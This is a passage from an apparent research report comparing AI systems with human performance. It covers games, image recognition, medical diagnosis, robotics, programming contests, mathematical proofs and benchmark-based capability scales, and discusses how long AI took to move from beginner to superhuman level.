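The search in the last step has to stay close to the program's original strategy. In tests, search with this limit raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218, but search without it lowered the rating to 1733 because it exploited habits of the program's own network that other opponents don't share. DeepMind had not managed to make search work in Stratego, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

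Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. With draws counted as half, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses. He also earned money for each win or draw. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games. These results are stronger evidence than the single short matches behind many of the board-game dates, and they put AI ahead of the best human players in 2025. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the paper on Ataraxos appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

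Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, while DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Based on a DeepNash researcher's recollection, they estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### StarCraft

StarCraft players gather resources, build bases and command armies on a map where they can see only the areas near their own units. Korzekwa starts his span in 1998, when the game came out, because he thinks a programmer could already have written a program able to beat a new player. Organised work began much later. Churchill, in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, dates the programming interface that competitors use to 2009 and the first competition to 2010. Counting from that competition, the span to DeepMind's AlphaStar is eight years instead of 20.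 The longer figure also joins two different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

On 19 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa, 5–0. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaStar would have won all five games about 3% of the time, so the result suggests that it was stronger than MaNa under the conditions of the match. But MaNa faced a different version of the program in each game and had little chance to learn how it played. Korzekwa writes that the win does not show that AlphaStar was stronger in general, and a dozen professionals had apparently finished above MaNa that year.

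DeepMind and its critics also disagreed about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar gave fewer commands per minute on average than professionals do. Critics replied that, despite this lower average, it commanded its units in short bursts faster and more precisely than any person could, and that many of a professional's clicks have no effect. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera. These advantages matter most in battles, where quick control of individual units can make up for a poor plan.

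Later results under stricter conditions were less one-sided. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to move the camera itself. That October, DeepMind reported that a version with tighter limits on its speed ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. The best professionals are in the remaining 0.2%, so on this evidence AI had entered the human range in StarCraft by 2019 but was not yet superhuman.

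### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI began with the simpler one-against-one game, and its program beat a leading professional in August 2017. Its five-player system, OpenAI Five, was beating amateur teams by June 2018. In August 2018 it lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

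The match limited teams to 17 heroes instead of more than 100 and left out some items that let a player control additional units. OpenAI Five also read the state of the game directly as data instead of from a screen. In the following days it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public, which shows that it was reliable, but few of those opponents were near OG's level. OpenAI Five did "beat top humans at Dota", as Perolat and colleagues write, but two games under restricted rules don't establish that it was superhuman at the full game.

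The evidence is better for Generals.io, a much simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server.

### The spans compared

The starting dates for these games are even less certain than those for the board games, and two of the games have no usable date. The final stages are better documented, and several were short. No-limit poker programs went from tying with professionals to clearly beating them in two years, and Stratego programs went from expert to superhuman in about three. Go programs also made their final advance quickly, after decades of weak play.

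| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman, or nearest dated result | Span (years) | From strong amateur (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker, two players | By 1984 | 2015, Cepheus essentially solves the game | More than 30 | At most 18 |
| No-limit poker, two players | By 1984 | 2017, Libratus | More than 30 | No clear date |
| No-limit poker, six players | No clear date | 2019, Pluribus | Unknown | No clear date |
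| Stratego | By about 2007 | 2025, Ataraxos | At least 18 | About 3 |
| StarCraft | Between 1998 and 2010 | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional | 8 to 20 | No clear date |
| Dota 2 | No clear date | 2019, OpenAI Five beats the world champions under restricted rules | Unknown | About 1 |

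## How long did seeing, diagnosing and physical skills take?

Games have winners, so a match can show whether a program is stronger than a person. For seeing, medical diagnosis and most physical skills, researchers first have to choose which people to compare the machine with, and they have often chosen very few. By the usual count, programs took three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one at labelling photographs, but by a stricter human standard they took at least eight. Programs that detect a common eye disease spent twenty years near the level of specialists. A robot now beats some professional table tennis players, but AI has not yet completed the move from amateur to superhuman in driving or housework.

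### Labelling photographs

The ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. Every team trained its program on the same set of roughly 1.2 million labelled pictures, and the organisers then tested it on different pictures. The program named five categories for each picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the official label. Allowing five guesses makes the test fairer, because a photograph often shows several things but has only one official label.

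The early entries relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as patterns of edges. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012, or 15.3% for a version trained on additional pictures, while the next best team had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the whole picture. The first layer of filters picks out simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine them into textures, parts and whole objects. Training sets the filters automatically, so engineers don't have to design the features themselves.

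AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at three to six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on how error is scaled, but that rate is based on only two years of contests. By 2014 all the leading teams used convolutional networks, and the winning error had fallen to 6.7%. Microsoft's 152-layer network, ResNet, reached 3.57% in 2015 when its developers combined several versions of it. The 2017 winner reached 2.25%, and the organisers then retired the contest.

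AI Impacts starts its three-year span with AlexNet, the first program to beat the median of the five untrained people AI Impacts tested. Programs would have reached beginner level in about 2011 if the standard had been the weakest of the five, who had an error rate of 26%, and in 2014, one year before the span ends, if it had been the strongest, who had 11%. Either way, programs took a long time to reach beginner level. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from LeNet, a pioneering image classifier of 1998, to AlexNet.

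The end of the span depends on even fewer people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, with two annotators. Each annotator saw a picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and took about a minute per picture on average, though some breeds of dog took several minutes. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

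The 5.1% that later papers call human performance is therefore the score of one man, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. Because he was tested on a sample of 1,500 pictures, his true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%. That lead is much too small to show that the program was better than Karpathy, but ResNet, with an error of 3.57% later that year, clearly was.

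Other standards move the date by several years:

| Human standard | Error to beat | When programs reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The less practised annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| The more practised annotator | 5.1% | 2015 (4.94%, then 3.57%) |
| Half the more practised annotator's error | 2.55% | 2017 (2.25%) |
| A picture counts as right if either annotator got it | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |
| The best of five trained people, with corrected marking | Not comparable | 2020 (roughly equal) |

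The four-year span in *AI Performance on Human Tasks* is supposed to start when programs got down to twice Karpathy's error, which is 10.2%. It starts in 2013, but that year's winner was still at 11.7%. Applying the rule strictly would start the span in 2014 and bring it back to three years.

The 2.4% in the table comes from 204 pictures that both annotators labelled. Both failed on only five, and Russakovsky and colleagues thought two of those had the wrong official label. The figure understates human error, because a real pair would have to settle on one set of guesses. But it shows that the two made different mistakes, so a single annotator's score falls well short of what people can do.

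The most careful comparison is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which took a year. The researchers re-marked 40,000 pictures so that a picture could have several right answers, then tested five trained people. Only the newest programs, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, which leave out the dog breeds, people were still 4% more accurate than the best program, and 10% more accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures. Every program did worse on the newer set, while people did equally well on both. By this standard, programs took at least eight years to go from amateur to superhuman, because in 2020 they had only matched the best person tested.

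The mistakes also suggest that ImageNet was an unusually favourable test for machines. About two-thirds of Karpathy's errors came from limited knowledge of the categories. He confused similar breeds and species, did not think of the right category, or had seen too few examples of it. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds but often missed small or thin objects, which accounted for about a fifth of its errors and none of his. Karpathy and his colleagues warned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" at recognising objects in general.

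### Everyday seeing

That warning still applies to the general-purpose models of 2026, which accept both text and pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one picture, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that aren't steaming. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

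Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, asks questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all four variants across repeated tries. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

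Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam is therefore a collection of known weaknesses, and these figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, an adult with normal sight hardly has these weaknesses.

Other tests show much larger gaps between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 questions that require looking around a picture systematically, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was very strong at reasoning and programming, got 3.5%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thirty people averaged 70.0% and the strongest model got 51.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 36.7%.

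AI models have particular trouble counting. *HumanSightBench* (2026) put 2,876 questions to eight models three times each, and for 62% of the counting questions, no model answered correctly on any attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models according to their cause. It attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and most of the rest to wrong inferences about things the picture did not show directly.

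But the models are better than people at some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments of how objects are arranged in a real scene, including after an imagined movement. On questions about which objects are closer or further left, people got 87.2% right and GPT-6 Astra got 94.2%. On questions that depend on a set distance, such as how many objects are near another one, the scores were 71.3% and 85.6%. People and models answered different selections of questions, so the margins are approximate. There is no single year in which AI crossed the human range in vision, because the same model can be above the range at judging distances and below it at counting mugs.

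### Detecting eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Two numbers describe how well a doctor or program does this: sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly clear.

The first program, in 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. Johnson's average for 14 ophthalmologists is about 82% and 95%. In 2016 a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease:

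| | Cases found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Program of 1996 | 88 | About 150 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82 | 45 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97 or 98 | About 60 |

The 1996 program already found more cases than the average specialist, but it raised three times as many false alarms. This record therefore covers only the last stage of progress to expert level. Johnson states that this stage took ten years, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart.

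Google's 2016 program was not clearly superhuman either. It raised more false alarms than the average ophthalmologist. Such a program can be set to flag fewer patients, which reduces false alarms but misses more disease. Across these settings, Google's program did about as well as the eight ophthalmologists tested alongside it.

Progress in between looks erratic. A 2007 program had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 77%, both lower than in 1996, and a 2013 program had 97% and 59%. The scores probably varied because researchers tested the programs on different sets of photographs, some harder than others. The 1996 program may therefore have been further from expert level than it appeared. Deep learning, the approach that AlexNet had made popular four years before Google's result, ended the long wait. On ImageNet, deep learning arrived just as programs were nearing the level of an untrained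 person, so most of the human range was still ahead of them and they crossed it quickly.

### Table tennis

Engineers built the first table tennis robots in 1983. The Vietnamese company TOSY began developing TOPIO, a humanoid player, in 2005. Until recently, researchers mostly tested such robots against beginners and amateurs, often under simplified rules and with equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. In 2024 DeepMind reported that its robot had won all its matches against beginners and just over half of those against intermediate players, but none against advanced ones. The robot could not serve, so its opponents always did.

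Sony AI's robot Ace plays table tennis under competition rules. It has an arm with eight joints, nine ordinary cameras, and three other vision systems that register only changes in the image and can measure the ball's spin. It reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). Ace learned its strokes in simulation and used them in the real world without further training.

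*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) presented Ace's first results, from matches played in April 2025 under the rules of the Japanese professional league. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). It lost both its matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one game across the two. In December 2025 Ace won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

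Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight more professionals in best-of-three matches between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. External umpires attended the matches against only four of the eight. Among those four, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, who was 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. It won half its matches against Igarashi, whose best men's world ranking was 211th, and a third of those against Ryuzaki, whose best was 99th. Ono, who had never ranked above 296th among men, beat Ace in every match of a session without external umpires.

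Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves could break through its defence. That estimate may be too high, because the professionals were playing Ace for the first time and Hirano said she could not read it as she would read a person. Opponents with more practice might find weaknesses, as professionals did with early poker programs. Ace also could not match the professionals' heaviest spin.

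Ace is therefore an expert but not yet superhuman. It went from losing to league professionals to beating women ranked in the top 30 in about a year, mostly through retraining. Sony AI enlarged its neural networks and trained it on shots from stronger opponents, but also gave the robot more powerful motors and made it over 4 kilograms lighter. If we count DeepMind's robot as beginner level, going from beginner to professional level took about two years. However, the two robots came from different companies, and Sony AI had been working on Ace since 2020.

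### Racing, driving and housework

Drone racing is the other sport in which machines have challenged champions. Pilots fly small drones through a series of gates while watching the view from an onboard camera. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift and the pilots all knew the indoor course in advance, and the pilots had a week to practise. One of two equal competitors could easily win 15 races out of 25, so the result suggests that Swift was among the best pilots, but not that it was better than them. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former league champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

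Driving on public roads has taken longer. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless race across the desert, and no vehicle got further than 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in 2025 its researchers reported that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The human average includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, and Waymo had chosen and mapped the roads its cars drove on. A careful professional driver would be a much harder standard. Serious crashes are so rare that nobody can identify the best human drivers from their records, which makes it hard to say when a machine has passed them.

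Housework has no usable dates. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* does not establish when robots reached beginner level, or whether they had. It traces humanoid robots back to WABOT-1 in 1972, which took about 45 seconds per step. Honda's ASIMO, from 2000, could twist the cap off a bottle, and Justin, a German robot introduced in 2008, later learned to make coffee and caught flying objects about 80% of the time. In 2018 OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl learned in simulation to turn blocks with its fingers. Each of these robots could do a few things well, and those with a wider range were usually far slower than a person.

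More recent robots are less specialised. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. Most adults can do this work in a stranger's home without special training, so even a beginner sets a high standard for robots.

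## How fast have general-purpose language models moved through the human range?

Chess engines, image classifiers and table tennis robots each do one thing, but a single large language model can write software, prove theorems and answer questions about chemistry. It is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text by predicting what comes next. In programming contests, language models went from middling amateur to better than the best human in about four and a half years. In mathematics, they went from primary-school exercises to famous open problems in about five years. But on abstract puzzles that most adults can solve, the best models of 2026 were only about as good as an average person.

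### Programming contests

Competitors in a programming contest get a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. The organisers run each program on test cases, so scoring doesn't rely on human judgement. Codeforces, a website that regularly holds such contests, rates its users on a scale much like Elo ratings in chess. Researchers can therefore compare an AI system with thousands of people, though only with people who choose to program competitively.

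In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a language model with extra training on programming contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that, on average across ten contests, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, with a range of 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. Yet its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months, according to *Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022). People who enter often are probably stronger than occasional competitors, so a program can finish near the middle of a typical contest and still rank well above the middle of all recent entrants.

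AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile in late 2023. Both systems wrote up to a million programs for each problem, then picked ten to submit using selection rules that engineers had designed.

OpenAI got further with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. During training, the model attempts many problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rates several models in simulated Codeforces contests, using problems that appeared after the models' training data ended.

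| System | Date | Codeforces rating | Share of people outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 1238 | 72% of recent competitors |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | May 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection procedure | 2024 | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | By February 2025 | 2724 | 99.8% |

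OpenAI's models gained 1,916 Codeforces rating points between GPT-4o and o3, in less than a year. Chess programs took almost half a century to gain about 2,100 points in chess ratings. Points from different rating pools aren't interchangeable, and starting from GPT-4o overstates the gain, because AlphaCode had rated 430 points higher two years earlier. Even so, the difference in speed is far too large for either problem to explain.

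Some of the gain came from making more attempts and choosing among them well. o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training in programming, had a rating of 1807 on its own. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The system also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. With the 50 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 213 out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem and a much simpler way of choosing them, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

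o3 had reached the same percentile as AlphaStar in StarCraft, with the best competitors still in the remaining 0.2%. To compare AI with those people, we need results from elite contests. At the 2025 Olympiad in Informatics, an OpenAI system with the usual limit of 50 submissions ranked sixth against 330 students, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI had not trained a model specially for the event this time. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, its models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder also reports.

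The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring about a dozen of the world's strongest contest programmers to Japan each year. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one open-ended problem, such as finding an efficient schedule, and the highest score wins. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. In 2025, an OpenAI model led the heuristic final for most of its ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Between the 2025 and 2026 finals, an agent from Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

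In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's system won both finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm final and the runner-up scored 4,300. According to the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the system got the maximum score and the runner-up solved three of the five problems. No human finalist solved either of the other two.

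One final in each division is a small sample, but the margins were wide. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former collegiate world champion, said the system usually solved everything in under an hour in tests on earlier competitions, and that six months before the final it could not have solved most of these problems. It is therefore reasonable to call AI superhuman at timed programming contests from mid-2026, about four and a half years after AlphaCode and a year and a half after o3.

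### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have ratings, so the best way to date AI's progress in mathematics is by the kinds of problem it could solve. In 2021, all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Even a few years ago, people mocked leading models because they could not multiply numbers consistently.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet access or other tools, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. Both models scored 35 out of 42, enough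 for a gold medal, and failed on the sixth problem, as Willison notes.

An Olympiad gold put AI among the best school-age mathematicians, but research is a different kind of task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open question. In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, that an Olympiad gold was still a good baseline for what to expect from AI, although it had helped to resolve a few open problems.

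That description was soon out of date. According to Quanta Magazine, the first historically significant proof from an AI model concerned a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully used on the problem before, though human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Fortune (2026) reports. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures that were resolved later that month, one of them 153 years old. On 1 August OpenAI published ten advances by an unreleased model, Astra. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's usual prices.

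In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. According to Leech and colleagues, the company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A typical result took the equivalent of three hours of a premium ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research at this level. For 42% of the problems, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

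One of these papers made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip whose horizontal coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none below 1/8.

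Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. People are taking longer to understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide for human readers, which in its November version still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

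The progress extends beyond this single proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than the total for 1992 through 2025, and the previous single-year record was four. Counterexamples can be easier to find by brute search, but they do not explain the increase, since they made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

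An older estimate gives a similar picture of the human rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open after a century. At that rate, the expected number resolved in six months out of 100 is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

The 32 resolutions in 2026 are about 90 times as many. AI Impacts used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and warns that its figure is probably biased, but the gap would still be very wide even if that figure were far off.

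djbinder calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and the evidence supports this for problems that people have already stated. The best mathematicians had worked on many of them for decades. Whether AI is also better at deciding which questions are worth asking is much less clear, since people chose these problems and in some cases helped with the proofs. For language models, the crossing from primary-school exercises to superhuman problem-solving took about five years, and only the last of those years came after the Olympiad golds.

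Success on any particular problem is still unlikely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, based on their difficulty and mathematical interest. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. That score on an exam would normally suggest a very weak candidate, but no human mathematician could expect to solve two of these problems within a week for $600 either.

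### Placing people on a common scale

Contests and conjectures cover only part of what language models do. For a broader measure, researchers combine many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with capability C will have the following score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

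expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A program fits C, D and α to all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, a model with a capability of 1 should score 12%, and models at 2, 3 and 4 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. The models at 2 and 3 are 38 points apart, but those at 3 and 4 are only 10 points apart because their scores are near the maximum. Distinguishing them well requires a harder benchmark.

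On the resulting scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but these numbers don't show how either model compares with a person. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* therefore added groups of people to the data as if they were models. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them by expertise and fitted a capability for each group. It then drew a straight line through the leading models' capabilities over time and read off when the line reached each group's capability.

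| Human group | Typical members | Capability | When the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Paid online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists at doctoral level | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Medallists and the best recorded individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

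On this scale, domain experts are 1.99 units above average humans and the same distance below top performers. Models took 29 months to cover the first distance and are forecast to take another 29 months to cover the second, at about 0.82 units a year. The forecast interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't include uncertainty about top performers' position on the scale. If their true level were half a unit higher or lower, the forecast date would move by about seven months.

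That doubt is considerable, because most groups have only two to four scores. The top-performer level is based on two people's scores. A three-time Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition questions. A leading player of a game about working out where a photograph was taken also got 90% on that task. Leading models had passed 90% on the MATH problems by 2025, so the photograph score probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. The skilled-generalist level is based partly on one computer science student, who got 40% on the same MATH problems.

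The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including several common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, because including them made average humans appear more capable than domain experts. Online workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests, on which they easily beat the models, while experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. The dates in the table therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. On those questions, AI went from the level of an average human to that of a domain expert in about two and a half years.

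### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the lab replaced the single capability with four. In the new version, each model or human group has four abilities, θ1 to θ4, and each benchmark has four weights, a1 to a4, for how much it depends on them. The expected score is roughly

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + a3θ3 + a4θ4 − d))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on an exam with four options per question. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Nobody told the program what the four skills were. The lab named them afterwards by looking at which benchmarks depended on each.

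Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and specialists scored 81.2%. On a test of chemistry knowledge, the corresponding scores were 80.9% and 43.3%. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups on this skill, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. These exams cover a whole field and a specialist knows only part of it, so scores depend more on wide recall than on scientific ability.

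On abstract puzzles, which the lab calls fluid intelligence, the best models had probably passed average people but not experts. A typical puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. If the trend continues, models will reach the level of domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. On long, multi-step tasks, such as changing a large piece of software or completing a freelance job, models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. The fourth skill covers older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the latest models, so the results don't show how well those models perform.

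These results depend heavily on assumptions, because the data is sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the lab ran the calculation without further assumptions, different runs found different sets of skills. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also nudged the estimates towards each new model in a family being better than the last.

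The requirement about experts matters most for the puzzles. A doctorate in chemistry does not obviously make someone better at finding patterns in coloured grids, and few experts have taken such tests. The finding that experts still lead on the puzzles therefore follows partly from the assumption.

Even with these constraints, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, models were close to passing every human group on long tasks but still below average people on abstract puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The order in which AI is overtaking people at these skills is fairly clear, since science exams come well before abstract puzzles in both placements, but the 2027 and 2028 crossing dates are little more than rough guesses.

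### Why one field can run ahead of the average

The lab forecasts that AI will match top human performers in October 2027, but in the summer of 2026 AI was already resolving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Both can be right because they measure different things.

A benchmark cannot measure ability beyond its hardest questions. A model that gets 98% on school competition problems would get about the same score if it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis. Harder tests help, but exam questions normally need known answers, so exams usually leave out open problems.

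Benchmarks also measure the share of questions a model gets right, whereas a field of research benefits from every success and loses little from failures. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried, which would be a terrible exam score but produced more than 230 solutions to previously unsolved problems. The gap between a model's score and its value to research is largest where a computer or a referee can easily pick out the correct answers, as in mathematics, whereas a 6% success rate would be useless in surgery or driving.

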